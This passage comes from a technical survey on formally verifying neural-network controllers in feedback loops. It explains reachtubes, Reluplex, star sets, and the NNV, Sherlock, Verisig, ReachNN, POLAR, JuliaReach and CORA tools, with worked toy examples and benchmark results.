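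Their algorithm automatically searches for a good measure of distance in each part of the state space. It encloses all values of the Jacobian there in a matrix of intervals and minimizes the growth rate over that matrix. The more accurate variant checks every combination of interval endpoints, up to 2^(n²) matrices for n state variables, or 65,536 for four. Another variant needs less computation and uses the matrix norm instead. *Automatic Simulation-Driven Reachability Using Matrix Measures* (Fan, 2016) presents a faster but looser algorithm that skips the search for a measure. Both works compare prototypes with Flow* and report advantages on large and complex systems, though the developers were testing their own methods. Later researchers learned the discrepancy from data.

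### Lagrangian reachtubes

The exponential bound multiplies worst-case rates over time, as if the direction of fastest growth always stayed the same. Lagrangian reachability instead uses the net stretching over a whole step. This idea comes from continuum mechanics, which describes a deformed body by tracking where each of its original points has moved.

The method uses the matrix F of partial derivatives of the final state with respect to the initial state, which describes how a small displacement at the start changes by the end. *Tight Continuous-Time Reachtubes for Lagrangian Reachability* (Cyranka, Islam and colleagues, 2018) restates the theorem behind it. Take a ball of initial states with centre x₀ and radius δ, and enclose all values of F on that ball in an interval matrix. Let ‖F‖ be the largest factor by which F can lengthen a vector. If Λ is at least ‖F‖ for every F in the enclosure,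 then every trajectory that starts in the ball ends within Λδ of the trajectory from x₀. For the oscillator, one long step gives a Λ of at most √3 even with ordinary distances, if the enclosure of F is tight. The general theorem also allows ellipsoids in place of balls, and their shape can change at every step. If M₀ = A₀ᵀA₀ and M₁ = A₁ᵀA₁ describe the old and new shapes, then Λ must be at least ‖A₁FA₀⁻¹‖ for every F in the enclosure.

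The original algorithm bounded the states only at discrete times. Cyranka and colleagues enlarge each ellipsoid until it covers the motion up to the next time point, and use an automated solver to check that the enlargement is sufficient. They also compute the ellipsoid's shape from an explicit formula, which is faster and more stable than the numerical optimization it replaces. Across their benchmarks, the resulting tubes compare favourably in volume with those of CAPD. Their implementation still calls CAPD to enclose F, so its guarantee depends on the kind of interval integration that Moore began. GoTube, a later Lagrangian method, provides a statistical guarantee instead of a deterministic one.

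## 2018 to 2020: the first tools for neural-network controllers

By 2017, reachability tools could enclose the motion of a plant under a known range of control values. To use them on a neural-network controller, engineers also needed a guaranteed bound on the network's outputs over a whole set of inputs. Running the network on sample inputs cannot provide this bound, just as simulations cannot prove safety, because some cases remain untested. Other researchers were already working on how to bound the outputs of networks that were not connected to a plant.

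### Bounding a network's outputs

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies one list of linear inequalities while its output satisfies another. For a safety check, the second list describes the bad outputs. Running the network once is enough to check a proposed input, but finding an input that meets both lists, or proving that none exists, is at least as hard as 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem asks for a way to set variables to true or false so that every clause, with three entries apiece, contains at least one true entry. No known algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of clauses.

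The proof builds a network that evaluates the clauses. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. For a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 otherwise. The output is the sum of these values over all clauses, and it equals n exactly when every clause is satisfied. A fast way to decide whether the output can equal n would therefore also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

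One detail of the published proof needs repair. A network's inputs are real numbers, and if every input is 0.5, the entries of each clause add up to 1.5 and every clause counts as satisfied. To exclude such inputs, Katz and colleagues require max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a small number ε for each input x. But this expression is 0 at x = 0.5, so that input is not excluded. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) = 0 instead repairs the proof, because between 0 and 1 this equation holds only at x = 0 and x = 1.

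Each ReLU neuron is either active, passing its input on unchanged, or inactive, returning zero. Once the status of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming is a quick way to settle the question. The difficulty is that n neurons have 2ⁿ combinations of statuses, and each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks has 300 neurons.

Katz and colleagues' Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It lets a candidate solution temporarily violate some ReLU constraints, repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when repeated repairs fail. Often only about a tenth of the neurons had to be split. Earlier specialized tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex proved in just under eight hours total that 42 of the ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another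 aircraft is directly ahead within a specified region. On another property, it timed out for four of the 45 networks.

These results cover a single evaluation of a network. They do not prove that two aircraft stay apart when one follows a series of advisories, a question Katz and colleagues left to future work.

### Alternating between network and plant

The first closed-loop methods alternated between a bound on the network and a reachability computation for the plant. Xiang and Johnson describe the procedure for general activation functions. In each control period, it bounds the network in three steps:

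1. Enclose the network's current inputs in a box and cut the box into smaller ones.
2. Pass each small box through the network layer by layer. A neuron's weighted sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower end and every input with a negative weight at its upper end, and largest in the opposite case. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease, so applying them to the two extreme sums gives bounds on the neuron's output.
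3. Merge the outputs from all the boxes into one set U of control values.

A reachability tool for the plant then advances the current state set by one control period under U, and the cycle repeats. Any sound tool works for this step, so existing methods for differential equations could be used unchanged. Smaller boxes in step 1 give tighter bounds but take longer to compute. On a network with two inputs and seven hidden neurons, Xiang and Johnson needed 0.06 seconds for 100 boxes and 0.38 seconds for 2,500. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so cutting each of five inputs into 50 intervals would produce 312.5 million boxes.

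The output set of a ReLU network can be computed exactly. Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems*, use the fact that a layer is linear wherever its pattern of active and inactive neurons stays the same. The inputs with a given pattern form a polytope, so the output set is a union of polytopes. The plants they study have the form x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), where A and B switch between several fixed pairs of matrices.

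The number of polytopes can multiply at every step. The example from Xiang and colleagues has two state variables and four hidden neurons. The neurons switch between active and inactive along four lines, which divide the plane into at most 11 regions. If every polytope split into 11 at each step, there would be about 26 billion after ten steps. Xiang and colleagues therefore replace the union at each step with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. This leaves one polytope per step but adds states that no trajectory reaches.

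The example alternates between two pairs of random matrices and uses a network with random weights. The initial set is the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], and the unsafe set is a square of the same size centred at (4, 4). The tube does not touch the unsafe set through step 5, which proves safety up to that point. By step 10 it overlaps the unsafe set, so the result is inconclusive, although none of 400 simulated trajectories becomes unsafe. The filled-in gaps may have caused the overlap, or an unsafe trajectory may start between the simulated points, which are 0.1 apart.

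### Dividing the state space into cells

Many controllers choose from a short list of actions instead of computing a continuous value. For these controllers, *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) divides the state space into small cells. A network verification tool finds every action the network could choose within each cell. The method then encloses the possible next states for each cell and action, and marks every cell the enclosure touches. The marked cells form the reachable set one step later. The slow network queries do not depend on the horizon, and most of the remaining work is looking up which cells lead to which.

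They first tried this on the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to gain speed. They used 341,523 cells and three ways of finding the actions:

- ReluVal, a tool that splits input boxes and tightens interval bounds on the network, needed 73 seconds.
- Reluplex needed about 16 hours. It reported three extra actions because its numerical tolerance admitted states just outside a cell. Extra actions can only enlarge the tube, so they do not threaten soundness.
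- Testing 100 random states in each cell missed one action in one cell. A tube computed from those samples would not have been a proof.

The resulting tube proves that the car reaches the top from every starting state. The network's command is −1, 0 or 1, and the proof still holds when a disturbance of up to 0.25 changes the command at every step. In simulations with disturbances that always opposed the car, it reached the top for all disturbances below 0.5. Julian and Kochenderfer attribute part of the gap between 0.25 and 0.5 to overapproximation and expect smaller cells to narrow it.

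The larger example is VerticalCAS, a simplified collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot to climb or descend. The system chooses among nine advisories once a second, while the other aircraft, the intruder, flies level. A collision means that the two aircraft are within 100 feet vertically when they lose horizontal separation. The analysis used 3.65 million cells and took 32.8 million Reluplex queries and 175 hours of processor time. It proved that no collision can occur if the pilot responds at once and accelerates within the assumed limits.

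The proof fails if the pilot may follow any advisory from the last three seconds. Julian and Kochenderfer describe how this could lead to a collision. A pilot told to descend keeps climbing for a few seconds and ends up above the intruder. The system then switches to "climb" just as the pilot starts to follow the outdated "descend", and the cycle repeats. When Julian and Kochenderfer prevented the system from reversing its advice more than once, the proof succeeded again. Checking the network alone could not have found this problem, because each advisory may be reasonable for the state in which the system gives it.

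### Star sets and NNV

Exact analysis of ReLU networks needs a set representation that is cheap to transform by a matrix and cheap to cut in two. Hoang-Dung Tran, Taylor Johnson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University adopted star sets for this purpose in 2019. A star is a set of the form

Θ = { c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ : Cα ≤ d },

where c is the centre, v₁, …, vₘ are the basis vectors, and Cα ≤ d is a list of linear constraints on the coefficients α = (α₁, …, αₘ). A zonotope is the special case in which the constraints only keep each coefficient between −1 and 1. With suitable constraints, a star can represent any bounded convex polytope.

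Applying a layer's weights and biases to a star set changes only its centre and basis vectors, and cutting the star with a plane only adds a constraint. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that applying the weights and biases takes less computation for a star than for a polytope stored as a list of inequalities on the states.

The program applies ReLU to one coordinate at a time. If the coordinate is never negative on the star, nothing changes. If it is never positive, the program sets that coordinate to zero in the centre and in every basis vector. Otherwise it splits the star in two, with an extra constraint for each sign, and sets the coordinate to zero in the negative half only. For example, suppose that the inputs to two neurons are

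z = (α, 1 − α), with −1 ≤ α ≤ 2.

This is a star with centre (0, 1) and basis vector (1, −1). Applying ReLU to both coordinates gives three stars:

- (0, 1 − α) for −1 ≤ α ≤ 0;
- (α, 1 − α) for 0 ≤ α ≤ 1;
- (α, 0) for 1 ≤ α ≤ 2.

The three stars together form the exact output set. Two neurons have four possible activation patterns, but here the neurons are never both inactive, so there is no fourth star. A large network can have many more patterns, and the number of stars can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

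The approximate method avoids splitting. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), which extends stars to images, describes the step for a ReLU neuron. If the neuron's input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the program introduces a new coefficient β for its output, with the constraints

β ≥ 0, β ≥ z, β ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the plane of z and β, these constraints describe a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the graph of ReLU. In the example, the first neuron has l = −1 and u = 2. At α = 0 its true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 2/3. The result is a single star, with one new coefficient for every neuron that might be either active or inactive. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) also describes a looser "relaxed" version, with a parameter that sets how much extra error to allow.

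Either method has to find the range of each coordinate over the star, which generally means solving linear programs. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, reduce this work by first estimating the ranges from those of the coefficients. NNV is their MATLAB toolbox for verifying networks and control loops. They tested it on the ACAS Xu property about an aircraft directly ahead, this time for all 45 networks:

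| Method | Proved | Violated | Unknown | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 42 | 3 | 0 | 28,454 |
| ReluVal | 42 | 3 | 0 | 416 |
| Exact stars | 42 | 3 | 0 | 1,371 |
| Approximate stars | 29 | 0 | 16 | 52 |
| Zonotopes | 2 | 0 | 43 | 3 |

Exact stars were about 20 times as fast as Reluplex, and ReluVal was three times as fast as exact stars. Approximate stars were much faster still and proved 29 of the 42 true cases. Run times for the exact method varied widely. A figure that appears to be the number of stars ranges from 88 for one network to 70,631 for another.

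### Cruise control with NNV

NNV can also verify closed loops. For discrete-time linear plants, it offers exact and approximate analysis. Exact analysis becomes slow because the controller splits the stars again at every step. Approximate analysis encloses all the stars in one box at the end of each step, which keeps the number of sets at one but brings back the wrapping effect. For nonlinear plants, NNV uses stars for the network and CORA's zonotopes for the plant.

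Tran and colleagues tested the approximate version on a car that follows another car, using a controller with five layers of 20 ReLU neurons each. The safety requirement is the same as in the ARCH-COMP cruise-control benchmark, but the cars start only 59 to 62 metres apart. They divided the lead car's initial speed into ranges one metre per second wide.

With a linear plant, NNV proved the system safe for the three ranges between 27 and 30 metres per second, in about 10 seconds each. It reported the system as unsafe for the three ranges between 24 and 27. In approximate mode, NNV reports a system as unsafe only if at least one of 1,000 random simulations violates the requirement.

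Adding a small friction term made the plant nonlinear, and all six ranges came out unsafe, each after roughly five to six minutes. Tran and colleagues call this surprising and explain that the network had learned from the linear model. They warn that a simulation model always differs somewhat from the real system. The warning is reasonable, but friction seems too weak to explain the result by itself. At 30 metres per second it slows a car by only 0.045 m/s², which changes the car's position by about half a metre over 5 seconds. A lead car that starts 2 metres per second faster gets about 10 metres further in that time. Unless the network reacts sharply to tiny changes in its inputs, friction should not make the fastest range unsafe when the linear model is safe even at 27 metres per second.

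The latest version of the toolbox, NNV3, still uses star sets and now also handles graph neural networks and video, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

### Losing track of which state produced which control

The alternating procedure gives the plant tool a set of states and a set of control values, but not which control value belongs to which state. To stay sound, the tool must combine every state with every control value, which causes the dependency loss seen in the toy loop.

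In Xiang and Johnson's own example, the plant is linear, and this happens when each step computes the Minkowski sum of A times the state set and B times the control set, which pairs every state with every control value. Cutting the state set into smaller boxes does not fix this, because the procedure merges the control values from all the boxes before applying the plant dynamics. Smaller boxes can at best make the control set exact, which was not enough in the toy loop.

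Dividing the state space into cells preserves more of the relation between states and actions. Julian and Kochenderfer store a separate list of actions for each cell, so their method pairs a state only with actions that the network chooses somewhere in the same cell. Smaller cells reduce the remaining error, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

For linear plants, stars can preserve the relation completely. If the state is x = c + Vα and the control value is u = e + Wα, with the same coefficients α in both, then the next state is

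Ax + Bu = (Ac + Be) + (AV + BW)α.

Each α stands for one state together with its own control value, so the sum never pairs a state with another state's control value. Tran and colleagues report that these shared coefficients eliminated the explosive growth they had seen with polyhedra. With a nonlinear plant, however, the next state is no longer a linear function of α. To preserve the relation between state and control value, a tool has to give the plant solver a formula for the control value in terms of the state, instead of a separate set of control values.

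## 2019 to 2026: replacing the network by a polynomial with an error bound

A trained network is already a formula for the control value in terms of the state, but it is much too complicated for a plant solver to work with. In 2019, researchers began to replace it with a polynomial that only has to be accurate on the current state set. In each control period, the tool finds a polynomial p and an error bound e such that

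N(x) ∈ p(x) + [−e, e]

for every x in the set. This encloses the network as a function, whereas the earlier methods enclosed only the set of its outputs. Every state now has its own narrow interval of control values, instead of sharing one wide interval with all the other states.

The plant solver starts the period with u = p(x) + w, where w is an unknown constant between −e and e, and encloses the motion for all x and all w. For each x, one of these values of w gives the real network's control value. The tube therefore contains every real trajectory, and the induction proof for reachtubes applies unchanged. Taylor models suit this method well because they also consist of a polynomial plus an interval.

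### The toy loop with a linear term

In the toy loop, x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5u(k) and the network computes u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals −x. Interval arithmetic makes the tube grow by a factor of 1.5 per step, although the true set halves.

Suppose that x lies in [−a, a]. On this interval, the graph of ReLU(x) lies between the parallel lines 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5a. Taking the line halfway between them and treating the rest as an error gives

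ReLU(x) ∈ 0.5x + 0.25a + [−0.25a, 0.25a],
ReLU(−x) ∈ −0.5x + 0.25a + [−0.25a, 0.25a].

Subtracting the first from the second gives the enclosure of the network:

u ∈ −x + [−0.5a, 0.5a].

The plant equation then gives x(k+1) ∈ 0.5x + [−0.25a, 0.25a]. Since |x| ≤ a, the new half-width is 0.5a + 0.25a = 0.75a.

| Step | Half-width of exact set | With intervals | With a line plus an error |
|---|---|---|---|
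| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 7.59 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 | 0.06 |

The tube now shrinks and never comes near the unsafe set x ≥ 2, so the system is provably safe for any horizon. It also proves that all trajectories are in the goal [−0.3, 0.3] at step 5, though they are actually there by step 2.

The new enclosure allows control values from −1.5a to 1.5a, a looser bound on the network's outputs than the exact range, [−a, a], that interval arithmetic gave. The tube is still tighter because the enclosure limits which control values can occur at each state. A value near −1.5a is possible only for x near a, where it pushes the state back towards zero.

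The remaining error comes from inside the network. ReLU(x) equals 0.5x + 0.5|x|, and ReLU(−x) equals −0.5x + 0.5|x|. The two |x| terms cancel in the real network, but the calculation gives each neuron a separate error interval, and these add up. An analysis of the whole network at once could find u = −x with no error. Sherlock and ReachNN approximate the whole network at once, while Verisig 2.0, POLAR and CORA work layer by layer. Later tools such as CROWN-Reach are also based on linear bounds with an error.

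### Sherlock: fitting a polynomial to samples

Sherlock began as a tool for finding the output range of a ReLU network. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, first combined these ranges with Flow* as the plant solver. They tried this on TORA, a cart with a rotating weight, with a 300-neuron network that runs once per second. Although the initial box was only 0.01 wide in each of the four state variables, the tube became too wide to be useful after two control periods. The combination also failed on every system in their main set of benchmarks. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the wrapping effect, which may well contribute, but dependency loss alone makes the toy loop fail in the same way.

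Their solution was to compute a polynomial rule for the controller in each control period:

1. Pick sample states from the current set, run the network on them, and fit a polynomial p to the results by least squares.
2. Cut the state set into boxes and approximate p on each by a linear function, so that the piecewise linear function f stays within a tolerance ε of p everywhere.
3. Find the largest and smallest values of N(x) − f(x) over the whole set with an optimization solver.
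4. Widen this interval by ε on both sides to get an error interval for p.

The samples affect only the quality of the fit. If they miss an important part of the set, p will be a poor approximation there and step 3 will return a large error, but the enclosure will still be sound.

Step 2 is necessary because comparing a polynomial directly with a network is a nonlinear optimization problem that is too large for current solvers. With a piecewise linear function, the comparison becomes a mixed-integer linear program, in which all constraints are linear and some variables must be 0 or 1. A ReLU neuron with input z and output y needs one such variable t and a constant M larger than any value that z or −z can take:

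y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ Mt, y ≤ z + M(1 − t).

If t = 1, these constraints force y = z, and if t = 0, they force y = 0. Each linear piece of f adds one more variable, and these variables select the piece that applies. Solving such a program can take exponential time, so Sherlock uses a fast local search to improve its current answer and calls the solver only when the search can't improve it further.

The number of pieces could also grow quickly with the number of state variables. Approximating x² + y² within 0.01, for x and y between −1 and 1, takes 15 × 15 = 225 pieces with tangent planes on a grid of equal boxes. Approximating x² and y² separately, with half the tolerance each, takes 15 + 15 = 30. Sherlock similarly splits its polynomials into sums of parts that each have few variables.

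With polynomial rules, the tube for TORA stayed tight for all 20 control periods of the test. For a larger initial box, 0.1 wide in each direction, Dutta and colleagues print the first rule:

u ≈ 0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄,

plus quadratic terms with coefficients below 0.001. The error is at most 0.018. Over the box, the linear terms vary by about 0.43, and the error interval is only a twelfth as wide. On a set this small, a network with 300 neurons is almost a linear function.

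The benchmarks had between 2 and 17 state variables. The implementation handled only ReLU networks, although the method could extend to other activation functions by replacing them with piecewise linear ones.

### Verisig: turning neurons into differential equations

Radoslav Ivanov and colleagues introduced Verisig in the same year for networks with sigmoid or tanh neurons. It rewrites the network exactly, using a property of the sigmoid σ. If z is a neuron's input, then the function g(t) = σ(zt) satisfies

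g′ = z·g·(1 − g), g(0) = ½.

After one unit of time, g equals σ(z), the neuron's output. For tanh, the equation is g′ = z(1 − g²) with g(0) = 0. A layer of neurons thus becomes a system of differential equations that runs for one unit of artificial time while the plant's state is held fixed. The next layer takes the results as its input, and after the last layer the plant resumes under the new control value. Network and plant together form a hybrid system, which existing reachability tools can analyse without modification.

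The rewriting adds no error, but the solver does, because it has to enclose the solutions of the extra equations in every control period. These equations add at least one state variable for each neuron in a layer. The rewriting does not apply to ReLU networks because ReLU is not differentiable at zero.

Verisig's results in two later comparisons are mixed. In *ReachNN*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019) ran Verisig on small plants with controllers of 20 neurons per layer. On one plant with two state variables, Verisig took 27 seconds to prove that a sigmoid controller reaches its goal after 60 control periods, while their own tool took 1,467 seconds. On two other plants, Verisig's tube blew up after 22 and 7 periods, before a proof was possible.

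Verisig 2.0, from 2021, passes Taylor models through the network layer by layer instead. At each neuron it replaces the sigmoid or tanh with a Taylor polynomial plus an error interval, and it uses preconditioning to slow the growth of the errors. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) reports that Verisig 2.0 solved 13 of 16 control problems with sigmoid or tanh networks. The largest it solved, a cruise-control system with six state variables, took 84 minutes. On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, it needed more than five hours for three control periods, and in the fourth its error intervals reached a width of about 10¹⁵. Both sets of results come from developers of competing tools, who may not have found the best settings for Verisig.

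### ReachNN: Bernstein polynomials and a Lipschitz bound

Sherlock handled only ReLU networks and Verisig only smooth ones, so neither could verify a network that mixes the two. ReachNN requires only that the network be Lipschitz continuous, which means that some constant L satisfies

|N(x) − N(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖

for all states x and y in the set. Networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh neurons all have this property.

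ReachNN approximates the network by a Bernstein polynomial. For a function f on the interval from 0 to 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is

B(x) = Σ f(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ(1 − x)^(d−k),

where k runs from 0 to d and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of d. The factors after f(k/d) are never negative and add up to 1, so B(x) is a weighted average of d + 1 values of the function, with the most weight on points near x. For any continuous function, the error tends to zero as d grows. With several state variables, ReachNN evaluates the network on a grid of points and multiplies the weights for the separate variables.

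To bound the error, ReachNN first computes the network's Lipschitz constant L layer by layer. Multiplying by a weight matrix W stretches distances by at most ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. ReLU and tanh never increase distances, and the sigmoid shrinks them by at least a factor of four. Multiplying these factors across all layers gives a valid L, which ReachNN tightens using the range of inputs each neuron can receive.

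A theorem about Bernstein polynomials gives an error bound, but that bound is usually far too large. ReachNN therefore divides the state set into small cells and compares the network with the polynomial at the centre of each. The error anywhere in a cell is at most the error at its centre plus L times the cell's diagonal, because the network and the polynomial each change by at most L per unit of distance. These samples therefore give a guaranteed bound, which random tests alone would not.

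In the toy loop, the weight matrices of the two layers each have norm √2, so their product gives L = 2, although the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The Bernstein polynomial of degree 1 is exactly −x, but the theorem gives an error bound of 2a, which is useless for a network whose output never exceeds a. With 100 cells, the sampling bound is 2 · 2a/100 = 0.04a, and the tube shrinks by a factor of 0.52 per step, close to the true 0.5.

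The number of cells needed for this accuracy grows quickly with the number of state variables, m. Each axis has to be divided into about L times the width of the set times √m, divided by the required accuracy. For L = 10, a width of 0.1 and an accuracy of 0.001, this comes to about 2 million cells in total for two state variables and about 16 trillion for four.

Huang and colleagues demonstrate ReachNN on the plant

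x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = ux₂² − x₁

with a controller that mixes ReLU and tanh neurons. A tube computed from output ranges grew out of control after about 25 control periods, while ReachNN proved in 589 seconds that all trajectories are in the goal set after 35. For a pure ReLU controller on the same plant, Sherlock was much faster, at 41 seconds compared with 3,184. A later version, ReachNN*, moved part of the work to a graphics processor.

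### POLAR: one neuron at a time

Huang and colleagues designed POLAR to avoid approximating a function of many variables. Every activation function has only one input, so POLAR approximates the neurons separately and combines the results with Taylor model arithmetic. It starts with a Taylor model of the current state, written as a polynomial in the initial state x(0). For each layer, it then does the following:

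1. Apply the weights and biases to the Taylor model, which gives a polynomial plus an interval for the input of each neuron.
2. Find the range [l, r] of each neuron's input.
3. Approximate the activation function on [l, r] by a polynomial in one variable and bound the error.
4. Insert the neuron's input into this polynomial, move terms above a fixed order into the interval, and add the error.

The output is a Taylor model of the control value, again in terms of x(0). The plant solver expresses the state in the same variables, so the analysis preserves the dependency between state and control from one period to the next.

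For step 3, POLAR can use a Bernstein polynomial or, if the activation function is smooth, a Taylor polynomial. For ReLU, the Bernstein polynomial's error can be bounded exactly without sampling. ReLU is convex, so its Bernstein polynomial p never lies below it. The gap is widest at zero, where it equals p(0), so lowering p by p(0)/2 leaves an error of at most p(0)/2 in either direction.

At degree 1 on [−a, a], this rule gives exactly the line and error used in the toy loop above. At degree 2, the Bernstein polynomial is

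p(x) = (x + a)²/(4a),

with p(0) = 0.25a instead of 0.5a. Subtracting the first neuron's polynomial from the second's cancels the quadratic terms, and the enclosure of the network becomes u ∈ −x + [−0.25a, 0.25a]. The tube now shrinks by a factor of 0.625 per step instead of 0.75.

For smooth activation functions, POLAR computes both polynomials and keeps the one with the smaller error. It compares them after step 4, because the polynomial that fits better on its own can give a larger error once combined with the earlier layers.

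The error intervals can also grow through wrapping. For example, if the weights of one layer turn an error box by 45 degrees and those of the next turn it back, enclosing the result in an upright box after each layer leaves a larger box than the original. POLAR avoids this with symbolic remainders. It stores the original error box together with the product of the matrices that act on it, and computes an upright box only when required. The extra work grows with the square of the number of layers.

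These techniques helped on the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, three control inputs and a controller with three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons. For an initial set of radius 0.1 and polynomials of order 3, symbolic remainders cut the width of the final error interval to about an eighth. They also reduced the running time from 352 to 287 seconds, because the plant solver had smaller sets to process. For a radius of 0.4, POLAR completed the 50 control periods only when it combined order 4, symbolic remainders and Bernstein polynomials, although it chose a Bernstein polynomial for just 3 percent of the neurons.

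POLAR solved all 28 problems in the comparison, and Huang and colleagues report that it was on average eight times as fast as the next-fastest tool. The hardest run took 1,271 seconds. Running time rises moderately with network size and steeply with the width of the initial set, because a wide set takes more polynomial terms to describe accurately. *POLAR-Express* (2023) presents a successor that handles ReLU more precisely and processes the neurons in each layer in parallel.

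### JuliaReach: converting between Taylor models and zonotopes

JuliaReach uses an algorithm that Christian Schilling and colleagues published in 2022. It combines two well-established methods, Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. In every control period, the tool converts the plant's Taylor model into a zonotope, passes the zonotope through the network, and returns the result to the plant solver as part of a Taylor model.

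To convert a Taylor model, the tool keeps the constant and linear terms and encloses everything else in a box. Take the state from the earlier example of Taylor models, with the error intervals left out:

u = 0.904667 + 1.01a + 0.1b,
v = −0.909333 + 0.19a + 1.01b + 0.1a²,

where a and b lie in [−0.05, 0.05] and u and v are state variables. The linear terms give the generators (0.0505, 0.0095) and (0.005, 0.0505). The term 0.1a² lies between 0 and 0.00025, so it becomes a small shift of the centre and a third generator, (0, 0.000125). The loss is tiny here, but it grows with the square of the set's width. Going back is exact, since a zonotope is already a linear polynomial in its coefficients.

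The main danger is the repeated conversion. If every period starts from newly named coefficients, the solver no longer records how the parts of the set vary together, and the errors soon make the tube useless. Schilling and colleagues designed their conversion to limit this loss, and reported that JuliaReach was the first tool to analyse every problem in the yearly competition for neural-network controllers.

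### CORA: polynomial zonotopes from start to finish

CORA avoids the conversion by using polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant. A polynomial zonotope is a set of the form

{ c + Σ mᵢ(α)gᵢ + Σ βⱼhⱼ : all αₗ and βⱼ in [−1, 1] },

where c is the centre, gᵢ and hⱼ are vectors, and each mᵢ(α) is a product of powers of the coefficients α₁, α₂ and so on, such as α₁² or α₁α₂. If every mᵢ is a single coefficient, the set is an ordinary zonotope. Products and powers allow curved shapes. The points (α, α²), for example, form an arc of a parabola. A zonotope has to treat α and α² as independent and can do no better than enclose the arc in a region with an area, such as the rectangle from −1 to 1 and from 0 to 1.

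The coefficients α describe how the coordinates depend on each other, and each β corresponds to one independent source of error. A Taylor model on a box has essentially the same structure, with its error interval in place of the β terms.

Kochdumper and colleagues, whose loop between network and plant appears at the start, pass such a set through each neuron in five steps:

1. Enclose the neuron's input in an interval [l, r].
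2. Choose a low-degree polynomial, for example a quadratic one, that is close to the activation function on [l, r].
3. Bound the difference between the two.
4. Evaluate the polynomial on the set, which polynomial zonotopes allow without further error.
5. Add the bound from step 3 as a new generator with its own coefficient β.

In the toy loop, the state is x = aα. With the degree-2 polynomial from the previous section, the outputs of the two neurons are

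0.25aα² + 0.5aα + 0.125a + 0.125aβ₁,
0.25aα² − 0.5aα + 0.125a + 0.125aβ₂.

Both contain the same α², so it cancels in the difference, leaving u = −aα + 0.125a(β₂ − β₁). An ordinary zonotope would have to replace each α² with a separate coefficient between 0 and 1, doubling the error and bringing back the factor of 0.75 per step. A quadratic chosen to minimize the maximum error on [−a, a] has half the error of the Bernstein polynomial.

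The control value and the state now share the coefficient α, and CORA passes them as one set to the plant analysis, which uses the linearization described earlier or a polynomial version of it. New generators accumulate at every neuron and every time step, so CORA has to merge the less important ones into independent generators, which loses some of the dependence. Kochdumper and colleagues report that their method outperformed others on a range of benchmarks. CORA can also refine a result automatically by finding the neurons whose errors matter most and reducing those errors until the specification holds or it reaches a limit on attempts.

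### How wide a set one polynomial can cover

The tools in this section choose polynomials differently, but most use Taylor expansions at least in part. A Taylor polynomial is extremely accurate near the point of expansion, but it has to cover the whole state set. In the preprint *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) prove how far from that point it can be used.

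The limit comes from the function's behaviour at complex numbers. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is smooth at every real number, but it has singularities at z = ±iπ, where e^(−z) = −1, so the denominator is zero and the function goes to infinity. A Taylor series converges inside the largest circle around its centre that contains no singularity and diverges outside that circle, even at real inputs. The sigmoid's Taylor series at 0 therefore converges for real x with |x| < π and diverges for |x| > π.

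On the interval [−4, 4], which extends beyond π, the Taylor coefficients shrink more slowly than the powers of 4 grow. At either end of the interval, the terms of degree 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 have sizes 1.00, 1.33, 2.13, 3.45 and 5.60, so adding more terms makes the approximation worse.

A Chebyshev polynomial approximation depends on the whole interval instead of one point. The degree-N version used here passes through the function's values at N + 1 points, which are spread over the interval and lie closer together near its ends. Xie and Alanwar give the largest errors on [−4, 4]:

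| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 0.00000000006 |

Convergence of the Chebyshev approximation depends on an ellipse around the interval, with its foci at the two ends, instead of a circle. The ellipse can be as thin as necessary, so it can always pass between the interval and singularities that lie off the real line. If the interval has half-width w and the nearest singularities lie at distance d directly above and below its centre, raising the degree by one divides the error by roughly

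ρ = d/w + √(1 + (d/w)²).

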